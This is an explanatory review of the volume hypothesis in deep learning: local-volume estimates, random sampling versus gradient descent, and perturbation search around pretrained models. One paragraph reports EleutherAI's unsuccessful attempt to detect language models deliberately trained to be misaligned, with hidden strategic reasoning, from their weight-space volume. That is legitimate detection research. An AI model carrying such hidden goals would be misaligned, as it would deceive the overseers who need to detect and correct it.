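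They mostly define a change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the network's output probabilities differ from those at the anchor. Their usual cutoff is an average of 0.01 nats over a set of inputs. For example, if two words each have a probability of 50 percent, a shift to 57 and 43 percent has a divergence of about 0.01 nats. The loss is an alternative measure, but the KL divergence needs no correct answers, is always zero at the anchor and keeps the region more compact.

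In each random direction, a binary search finds the distance at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. The method then adds up the initialization density along the line from the anchor to that point, giving more weight to distant points because there is more volume farther out. The estimate is the average of these sums over many directions, multiplied by the surface area of a unit sphere in N dimensions. The region includes only points that can be connected to the anchor by a straight line that doesn't cross the cutoff.

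The average is correct in principle, but in practice the estimate is nearly always much too small. For ordinary volume, a line of length r counts in proportion to r^N, so in a million dimensions, a line 1 percent longer than another counts 10^4321 times as much. Almost all of the average comes from extremely rare directions in which the network tolerates large changes, and a sample of a hundred or even a few thousand directions will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that their estimates were very close to the largest value in each sample.

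A stretched ellipsoid shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of its axes have radius 1 and the other half have radius 100. It has the same volume as a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit its length, so nearly every sampled line is about 1.41 long. For a network with 4810 weights, the volume estimated from these lengths would be too small by a factor of about 10^4086.

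Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. Their adjustment uses Adam's running averages of squared gradients, which indicate how sharply the loss curves along each weight, and it raised the estimates considerably. With either version, the chance of exceeding the true value by a factor of k is at most 1/k. Large overestimates are therefore very unlikely, and the higher of two estimates is almost certainly the better one, but nobody knows how far even the improved estimates fall short.

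The region also leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space. Reordering the hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change what a network computes. A layer of 64 units has about 10^89 orderings, all equally probable under the initialization distribution. This factor is small compared with an error of thousands of orders of magnitude.

### One language model

The best-known result concerns Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of randomly drawing a network within 0.01 nats of it at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8). They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

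This averages about 11.6 orders of magnitude, or 39 bits, per weight. Single precision stores a weight in only 32 bits, and rounding to that precision should hardly affect what the model does. So the estimate is probably far too small, unless many of the trained weights are much larger than the initial ones. Some Pythia matrices do grow that much, and both explanations may be partly right.

Even a much looser cutoff would leave the estimate for Pythia extremely small. The estimate grew roughly as the cutoff to the power N/2. Raising the cutoff a hundredfold, to 1 nat, would let the weights move about ten times as far in every direction. This would add one order of magnitude per weight to the estimate, but the exponent would still be around −330 million.

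A number like this is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, because every other network that predicts text equally well may be at least as improbable. Only comparisons between networks that fit the same data can test the hypothesis.

### Which networks have small local volumes?

Local volume generally falls as a network learns. In Pythia 31M it fell rapidly early in training, then smoothly and roughly exponentially. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted a decline because the negative logarithm of the local volume measures how much information it takes to specify the network's behaviour, given the initialization distribution, and that amount should grow as the network learns more.

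They also predicted that networks which generalize badly would have smaller volumes than others with equally low training loss. To test this, they trained two copies of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one copy by adding a term to its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones. By the end of training, its local volume was smaller than the other network's, whether they measured behaviour on new images or on the ordinary training images, where the two networks were hard to tell apart.

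For much of the run, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had the larger volume. At that point, its performance on new images began to diverge sharply from its performance on the poisoned set. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term only slowed its learning at first. If so, the early difference fits their account, but it also means that a larger volume can be a sign that a network has learned less.

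*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found the same effect of poisoning in other networks, using ordinary volume and a cutoff on the training loss. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3 percent of the training set made the region noticeably smaller. But correctly labelled images shrank it too. The paper also compared networks trained on 60 MNIST digits with networks trained on all 60,000, by measuring how far their weights could move before the loss on the 60 digits became too high. The networks trained on all the digits had much smaller regions, although they classified about 98 percent of new digits correctly, compared with about 68 percent for those trained on 60.

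A small volume can come from memorizing wrong answers or from learning more of the true pattern. Poisoned data shrank the region more than the same amount of correct data did, which suggests that most small regions contain bad solutions, but volume alone doesn't identify the exceptions. In modular arithmetic, the volume fell steadily during grokking while accuracy on new problems eventually rose, contrary to the simple rule that better solutions have larger volumes.

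Local volume has also been disappointing as a practical tool. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, tried it on small networks learning modular addition. Training usually reduced the volume, but networks using one kind of unit had similar volumes to networks using another, even though the two learned differently. The group also expected larger weights or more layers to reduce the volume of untrained networks, but they did not.

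EleutherAI later tried to pick out language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group expected a model doing a lot of hidden strategic reasoning to be easier to disrupt by changing its weights. But the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and the method separated the two groups poorly. It also did poorly at spotting anomalous inputs. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best of the other methods scored 0.76. The group then dropped this line of research.

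### Outcomes and the starts that lead to them

Local volume measures the probability of drawing an outcome directly at random. Training instead starts from randomly drawn weights and changes them, so the probability of an outcome depends on how many starting points lead to it.

In the linear model with a million weights, these two probabilities differ almost as much as two probabilities can. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the sum of squared errors shrinks every output by a factor of e per unit of time. The table gives the share of starts whose 1000 outputs are all within 0.1 of zero after a given training time.

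| Training time | Share of starts that fit the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^−1099 |
| 1 | 10^−669 |
| 2 | 10^−268 |
| 3 | 10^−20 |
| 4 | 99.995% |

The low-loss set has a measure of 10^−1099 throughout, but the set of starting points that lead into it grows until it includes nearly all of them.

When there are several kinds of solution, the most probable kind can differ between the two measures. Suppose a model has a single weight, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and its loss has one minimum at −1 and another at 2, with a ridge between them at 0.5. The minimum at −1 is sharp, with low loss only within 0.001 of it, while the minimum at 2 is broad, with low loss anywhere within 0.1. A draw conditioned on low loss lands near 2 about 96 percent of the time. Gradient descent ends near −1 in 69 percent of runs, because 69 percent of starts are on that side of the ridge.

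Scherlis and Belrose express this with a simple identity. For two kinds of solution, A and B, the odds that training ends in A rather than B equal

(measure of A / measure of B) × (density in A / density in B),

where the density is how many times more probable training has made the region than it was under the initialization distribution. In the one-weight example, the broad minimum has about 22 times the measure of the sharp one, but training raises the density at the sharp one about 50 times as much. One version of the volume hypothesis that they propose says that, for suitable kinds of solution, the first ratio outweighs the second even at the end of training. This is plausible if measures differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, but in high dimensions the densities can differ by as much.

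They use another toy model to show how gradient descent distorts the density within a single valley. Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1 in each. Running gradient descent for a time of 3 shrinks the spread in the first direction by a factor of e³, to 0.05, and in the second by a factor of e¹², to about 0.000006. A Bayesian posterior with a spread of 0.05 in the first direction would have a spread of about 0.025 in the second. So the trained weights are far too concentrated along the steep direction to be draws from the posterior. Random noise during training would correct this if equally strong in all directions, but SGD noise tends to be stronger in steep ones.

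This is why Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples individual weight vectors from the posterior. Their objection does not rule out the weaker form, which concerns only how training runs are divided among valleys. If every run rolls down into the valley where it started, each valley's share of the runs is the measure of its whole catchment area, regardless of how sharp its floor is. The hypothesis then holds only if valleys with large floors have proportionally large catchment areas. That may be true of real networks, but neither a short distance moved nor an estimate of local volume can establish it.

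Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the measure of the starting weights directly, possibly with the training Jacobian. Training multiplies the volume of a small box of starting weights by the product of the Jacobian's singular values. If these are 0.05 and 1, for example, the box shrinks to a twentieth of its size, so each patch of trained weights comes from a patch of starting weights 20 times as large. Computing the Jacobian currently takes too much compute for language models. With small networks, researchers can instead count how often training produces each behaviour and compare the counts with those from random sampling.

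## Does gradient descent find the same solutions as random sampling?

With very small training sets, researchers can draw weights at random until some fit the data, then compare the resulting networks with trained ones. With larger training sets, they have to estimate the results of such sampling. Randomly drawn networks that fit the data usually do much better than chance on new examples, because random weights tend to produce simple functions. In most of the direct comparisons, networks trained by gradient descent do better still.

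### Why random weights favour simple functions

Many weight vectors produce the same function, and some functions have far more of them than others. In the three-weight network, random initialization produces one of the two constant functions with probability 26/48, and one of the other 12 functions the network can compute the rest of the time.

A larger example shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, and each of its 1100 weights is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each weight vector then has a probability of 3^−1100, or about 10^−525. Suppose a function needs only three hidden units. The network computes it if the 30 weights into those units and their three output weights have the right values, and the other 97 output weights are 0. The remaining 970 weights can take any values, so the function has a probability of at least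 3^−130, or about 10^−62. If a function needs every weight, only the order of the hidden units can vary, and its probability is about 10^−367.

Pakman and colleagues summarize several studies of how random weights favour simple functions. In 2019, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that the probability of getting a function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function gets more complex. If each extra bit of description halved the probability, a function needing 100 more bits than another would be about 10^30 times less probable. In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that most of weight space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a similar exponential decline, but the bias weakened and generalization got worse when they moved networks towards a "chaotic" regime.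 The strength of the bias therefore depends on the architecture and the initialization.

Nobody can compute the length of a function's shortest description in general, so these studies use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues used the share of inputs for which the function gives a different answer on some nearby input. Among functions that fitted the MNIST training data, those that were simpler by this measure tended to have higher conditional probabilities and make fewer errors on new digits.

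### From simplicity to generalization

A function with a large initialization measure is easier to learn because guess and check tries fewer wrong functions before reaching it. Suppose the right function has measure p. It fits any correctly labelled training set, so guess and check stops after at most 1/p guesses on average. A function that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs fits m independent examples with probability 0.95^m. If guess and check makes K guesses, the chance that at least one of them is this bad or worse and still fits the data is at most K × 0.95^m, which is small once m is well above 20 × ln K. K is seldom much larger than 1/p, so the number of examples needed grows with log(1/p).

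Random weights produce the three-unit function with probability at least about 10^-62. With 3000 examples, guess and check therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of selecting a function that is wrong on less than 5 percent of inputs. Ruling out bad functions among all 3^1100 weight vectors would take about 24,000 examples. The 3000-example guarantee applies to any draw conditioned on fitting the data, so it doesn't require making 10^62 guesses. Pakman and colleagues credit this form of the argument to two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

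The guarantee gets weaker as the network gets wider. Of the 130 weights that have to be right in the example, 97 only switch off spare units, and each additional unit adds one more such weight. Continuous weights create another problem, because a random weight is never exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026) solve this in *Deep lifts* by letting every weight vary within a small range and proving that the output stays within a set tolerance.

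Their theorem covers ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded interval. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random large network that fits m examples is wrong on a fraction of inputs of order at most wdWD/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, far below the large network's weight count of about 9 million, but the bound still doubles when W doubles.

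Madhow and Wang also allow wrong training labels, which the network has to fit. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the error is at most of order Wε for suitable training sets. At width 1000, this bound is useless once one label in a thousand is wrong.

### How often training finds each function

A guarantee about random draws doesn't establish whether training resembles them. Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing how often gradient descent and random sampling produce each function. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1024 units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, then recorded the network's answers on 100 new images. They counted each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers as a different function.

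Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would never work, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the random draws. As a network with random weights gets wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, a limit called a Gaussian process. They could use standard formulas to compute this distribution and condition it on the training labels without drawing any weights. They then drew a million sets of answers from the conditioned distribution and compared them with the answers of a million trained networks.

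The average error was 1.61 percent for the random draws and 1.88 percent for SGD. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96 percent of the random draws and 97.7 percent of the trained networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each sample, and their frequencies in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Only about one in 10^25 of all possible functions makes three errors or fewer. Results were similar with convolutional networks, film reviews and other optimizers, and the agreement improved as the training set grew from 1000 to 20,000 images.

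The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of matching functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so 100 error rates, one per image, largely determine the frequency of every function. Networks found by the two methods mostly had difficulty with the same images and misclassified them at similar rates.

Their main approximation also differs from guess and check because it treats the labels as target outputs of −1 and 1. It therefore favours draws whose outputs are near those targets, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. In some experiments they required only the right class, which needed a further approximation. The frequencies were still strongly correlated but further from equal, possibly because of that approximation.

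The agreement mostly disappeared when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels. The average error, now on 50 test images, was 5.8 percent for the random draws and 13.4 percent for the trained networks. Training also found the functions produced by 99.3 percent of the random draws, but only 24.3 percent of the trained networks had a function that the random draws also produced. They explain that noisy labels make the conditional probabilities of different functions more equal, so other influences on training can outweigh the remaining differences.

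Even with clean labels, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average error of networks trained with Adam from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. A conditioned draw has no batch size, so it can't predict this difference.

Mingard and colleagues also sampled 10 million runs of the neural tangent kernel model, which describes lazy training of an infinitely wide network. The functions in this sample accounted for only 65.8 percent of the networks trained with SGD, compared with 97.7 percent for the random draws. In this experiment, treating training as a conditioned random draw was therefore more accurate than treating it as lazy training.

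### Guess and check on a few images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on actual networks, which limited them to very small training sets. The networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD, and so were networks trained with Pattern Search, an optimizer that uses no gradients. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization depends little on the choice of optimizer.

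Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the tie to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights of that size produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then nearly stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the image would change the predicted class.

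Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2000 networks per method and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With He initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent. The change did not help guess and check, because rescaling the layers of these networks doesn't change their classifications. Guess and check therefore made between four and five times as many errors as SGD with He initialization.

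They also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on new images. SGD moved them to better parts of the low-loss set, so its advantage did not come only from finding that set.

The two groups also disagreed about the effect of width. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses after dividing each network's output by the Frobenius norms of its layers, and found that guess and check seemed to improve with width. But the Frobenius norm of a random matrix grows with width even when its effect on signals does not. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how sharply the output can change with the input, and the trend reversed. When they averaged over all the networks that fitted the data, the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed with width,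 while SGD improved.

These experiments used at most 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 photographs, always from two classes. A method that generalizes poorly from 16 images might do much better with 16,000, but guess and check can't test this.

### Estimating volumes too small to sample

Physicists have long had methods for estimating the number of rare states in systems too large to sample directly, and these methods also work on weight vectors. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of them to a small network that classified points arranged in spirals. Among the weight vectors that fitted the training data, those in the largest part of the volume classified new points very accurately.

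In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to four tasks, including language modelling. They treated the logarithm of volume as an entropy and estimated it with algorithms from molecular simulation. According to the 2026 journal version, networks typical of the largest volume at low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. This advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

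*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes an even larger advantage for random sampling in tasks that produce grokking. It compares gradient-based training on these tasks to cooling a liquid so quickly that it gets stuck as a glass. An experimental optimizer based on volume estimates avoided grokking's delay and found solutions that generalize despite their long weight vectors.

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why these results conflict with those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected that the size of the training set decides which method generalizes better, so they compared random sampling with gradient descent using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

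Their networks had weights of either −1 or 1. The base model had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights in total, which allows about 10^22,866 weight vectors. These vectors all have the same length, about 276, so length can't explain why some generalize better than others.

To find the typical accuracy of a random draw, they estimated how many weight vectors classify every training image correctly and also reach a given accuracy on 10,000 test images. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through weight space and improves its estimates as it goes:

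1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually between three and nine).
2. Compare the estimated numbers of networks with the old and the new accuracies. Always accept a move to a rarer kind of network, but accept a move to a kind that is 1000 times as common with a probability of only 1/1000.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current kind of network by a fixed factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
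4. Once the walk has visited all the accuracies about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and start counting visits again.

If the estimates were exact, the walk would visit rare and common accuracies equally often, so equal visit counts suggest that the estimates are good. The walk ends when the factor is within 0.001 percent of 1. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks between them. The longest computation still took 645 hours.

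The number of networks fell so steeply on either side of its peak that a randomly drawn network would almost certainly be near it. The table compares the accuracy at the peak with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on all the images at once and by SGD on small batches. All the figures are for the base model. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothes.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
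|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent narrowed from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the training set grows. But with 600 images, both forms of gradient-based training still outperformed random sampling by 5.4 to 13.5 points on both data sets and in a deeper and a wider model.

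The accuracy gap between SGD and random sampling narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of model and data set, though by less than the spread between training runs. We would also expect the gap in percentage points to shrink between any two methods that both improve towards 100 percent. With more images, the ratio of random sampling's errors to SGD's rose for all three models on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

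Training set size probably can't explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues used training sets of about 40 to 2500 examples, which overlaps with the range where Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent did clearly better than random sampling. The studies also differed in their tasks, their network widths and whether the weights were continuous, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

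The largest network in the Wang–Landau experiments had 151,862 one-bit weights, whereas large language models have billions of weights that can each take many values, and they learn from trillions of tokens. Pakman and colleagues say they did not set out to model large-scale training, and a trend over three training set sizes is weak evidence of what random sampling would do at that scale.

### Width and depth

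*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. Its theorems concern matrix factorization, a simplified model that must recover a matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The true matrix has low rank, so it takes far fewer numbers to specify than it has entries. For example, a 10 by 10 matrix of rank one has 100 entries but only 19 independent numbers. Fifty measurements may be enough to identify it among matrices of rank one, but infinitely many matrices of higher rank also fit those measurements. The model represents its estimate as a product of weight matrices, one for each layer.

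As the width grows, guess and check eventually does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The theorem covers linear, tanh and sine units, but not ReLU. With linear units, each entry in the product of the weight matrices is a sum of very many random terms, so the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent can generalize well on this task, so this is a proven case in which it can generalize better than random sampling.

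Increasing depth has the opposite effect. With linear units and suitably normalized Gaussian weights, guess and check approaches perfect generalization as the number of layers grows. The product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each layer increased the ratio of the two largest singular values by 10 percent, 100 layers would increase it almost 14,000-fold, and the product would be very close to rank one. Random draws from a deep model therefore tend to give matrices of low rank, as the task requires.

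The studies of other networks do not follow one pattern either:

| Study | Model | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Image classifiers, up to 32 images | Little change | Worse |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary image classifiers, up to 600 images | Mostly better | Mixed |

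The theorem about width is the most certain of these results, but it applies to a model that lacks the features that make neural networks useful for images or text. For ordinary classifiers, the effects of width and depth seem to depend on the network and the data.

### Why more data helps random sampling

In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of random sampling on MNIST rose from 28.5 to 75.0 percent as the training set grew. More data removes solutions from the low-loss set, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* measured how quickly the low-loss region around a trained network shrinks as the training set grows. In image classifiers, the farthest the weights could move before the loss became too high was roughly proportional to a power of the number of training examples. For one fully connected MNIST network, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened this distance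 by about a third.

With 100,000 weights, a change of this size would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10^18,000. The distance fell more slowly in architectures that already did well with little data. A convolutional network had an exponent of −0.085, so its distance fell by only about 18 percent.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* argues that more data helps because it eliminates the larger regions of worse solutions first. The best solutions already fit a small training set, but they occupy so little volume in weight space that training almost never finds them. As data is added, a good solution can take up a larger share of the remaining volume even while its own volume shrinks.

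This account worked for the image sets but not for modular arithmetic or points arranged in a spiral, where networks trained on enough data sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on even more. The paper suggests that there may be more of these smaller regions, which would make up for their size. That could also explain how local volume falls during grokking even though *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* attributes a large total volume to good solutions. But a method that measures one region at a time cannot test this suggestion.

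### Which form of the volume hypothesis survives?

The best-supported version of the claim concerns only the architecture. In many networks, most low-loss weight settings generalize much better than chance, provided the right answers are fairly simple. With 600 MNIST images, typical random solutions reach 75 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Madhow and Wang's theorem explains how this can happen. The result for wide matrix factorizations shows that it isn't true of every architecture.

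The stronger claim that random sampling generalizes as well as gradient descent does not hold in general. Peleg and Hein's experiment tests this most directly because they used actual random samples and a properly initialized optimizer, and random sampling generalized clearly worse. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that random sampling can generalize better on some tasks, especially in narrow networks. Still, good generalization in practice often depends on gradient descent.

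Treating a trained network as a random draw assumes that training selects behaviours in proportion to their volume in weight space. Mingard and colleagues' experiments support this as an approximation for wide networks with plenty of clean data. The assumption fails for the binary networks. Random draws from their low-loss set concentrate tightly around 75 percent accuracy, while gradient descent averages 88.5 percent, so training reliably reaches solutions that are very rare within that set.

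Whether such a gap is a small correction depends on the scale. Of all the ways to label 10,000 test images with ten classes, about one in 10^5200 is at least 75 percent correct, and about one in 10^7400 is at least 88.5 percent correct. On this logarithmic scale, the architecture and training data account for about 70 percent of gradient descent's success without the optimizer. But random sampling makes more than twice as many errors as gradient descent.

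Conditioned draws are therefore a reasonable first guess at what a trained network will usually do, at least on inputs like those in its training data. They are much less reliable for uncommon behaviours. A behaviour that appears in 5 percent of conditioned draws could plausibly appear several times as often after training, or almost never. In the three-weight network, for example, long training eliminated an outcome with a conditional probability of 7 percent.

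## What does random sampling find around a pretrained model?

Guess and check from random initial weights works only for tiny problems. But much of a language model's training starts after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict large amounts of text. A random guess at this stage is a perturbation of the pretrained weights, made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one.

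These draws also lie on a thin shell, for the same reason as random initial weights, but the shell is centred on the pretrained weight vector instead of the origin. Its radius is σ√N. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.005, the radius is about 420, with a spread of only 0.0035, and two perturbed models are about 590 apart.

### How many perturbations help

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a perturbed model scores at least m higher than the original on a given task. If 30 of 1000 perturbed models gain 5 points or more, the density at that margin is about 0.03. They measured the density with σ = 0.005 around Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that it rose with model size at several margins. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share of perturbed models that at least matched the original rose from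 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

Those shares include ties, and noise that randomly raised or lowered scores would give 50 percent or slightly more. The shares mainly show that large models tolerate noise that ruins small ones. The rise in density at a margin of 5 points is better evidence that improvements are common near large models.

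Gan and Isola also ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, and it rose with model size. Gan and Isola describe the perturbations as specialists that improve one task while hurting others, but unrelated rankings don't imply a trade-off. If the rankings are unrelated, a perturbation that helps with arithmetic could be about average at chemistry. A general trade-off would make the rankings negatively correlated, which would push the result above 1.

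### Letting the best perturbations vote

RandOpt is a training method that uses no gradients. It draws 5000 perturbations with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote among their answers. The search requires generating a million answers, and every later question requires 50, according to the formula in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026).

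Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that make high-scoring answers more probable. All the methods used the same amount of training computation. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 87.1% |
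| Qwen2.5-3B, chemistry | 38.5% | 44.7% | 49.7% | 42.3% |
| OLMo3-7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo3-7B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| OLMo3-7B, chemistry | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because the PPO and GRPO models answered each question only once. Giving them the same vote over 50 answers raised their accuracy on Countdown with OLMo3-7B to about 79 percent and closed more than half of the gap. RandOpt did much worse with only the best perturbation than with 50, but still better than the original model.

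About three fifths of RandOpt's gain with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K came from fixing the format of answers. Gan and Isola scored the answers with a strict rule that rejects a correct number in the wrong format, and RandOpt reached 86.7 percent. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

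### Do the gains depend on the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, ran the original code and obtained similar gains. They then tried to reproduce those gains while perturbing less of the model. Perturbing one transformer block of OLMo3-7B produced much of the improvement on Countdown.

Next, they left every weight alone and added random biases to the logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each token. Each copy of the model received one random number per token and kept the same numbers for every question, so one copy might always lean slightly towards "therefore" and another towards "wait". Selection and voting worked as before. The table compares this with other methods on OLMo3-7B:

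| Task | Original | Vote on ordinary samples | Perturbed weights | Biased logits | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 62.0% |
| Chemistry | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 31.9% |

In a larger comparison with equal search budgets, biased logits and perturbed weights showed no statistically significant difference on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did significantly better on three of the other six. For strong models, most of the gain came from a vote among ordinary random samples, with no selection.

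Averaging the selected models' weights, instead of letting the models vote, gave almost no improvement, probably because averaging brings the weights most of the way back to the original model. Fifty perturbations from the shell are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their average is only about 1/√50, or 14 percent, as long as one of them.

A perturbation can also count as an expert without being good at the task. On the chemistry task, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score to 24.9 percent, while voting on ordinary samples scored at most 6.9 percent. But the perturbed models chose the most common type of reaction 76 percent of the time, and always choosing it would have scored 31.9 percent.

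Dufour and colleagues explain that the two methods match because a small change to the weights mainly shifts the logits. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation reproduced 89.7 percent of the changes in the model's preferred next token. This fell to 47 percent at 0.004 and 25 percent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005 and without voting, so the explanation fits the density measurements less well than it fits the voting method. Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's success is weak evidence for useful structure in the weights near a pretrained model, though they don't rule out such structure.

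Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggest in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* that the pretrained model already has the abilities in question and that random perturbations sometimes get it to use them. They trained one vector per layer and added the same vectors to the model's activations for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA. If adding fixed vectors can help this much, it is less surprising that random perturbations sometimes help.

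Even if experts are dense, a given search method may not find them. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared searches with equal budgets on Countdown and got mixed results that depended on how the search chose its winner.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Reinforcement learning reaches similar accuracy much closer to the pretrained weights. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 20.5 to 74.5 percent, and the weights moved a distance of 1.00. After training on three more tasks, the distance was 1.84.

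For a model of this size, even RandOpt's smallest perturbations are about 63 long. But they typically extend only 0.001 along the direction in which GRPO moved the weights, so a random draw has essentially no chance of including GRPO's whole update. Perturbations that help must do so mostly by moving the weights in other directions.

Hoy and colleagues also trained the model with evolution strategies, a method that repeatedly tries random perturbations and moves the weights towards the better ones. It reached 75.1 percent on Countdown, but the weights moved 87.3, and 173.0 after all four tasks. Almost all of this movement was accidental. In directions that don't affect the score, the method takes a random walk, and the expected distance is

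learning rate × √(N × steps / perturbations per step).

With a learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 30 perturbations per step, this gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The distance alone is therefore almost no evidence of how much the model learned. The two methods' updates were nearly perpendicular, yet accuracy did not collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two trained models.

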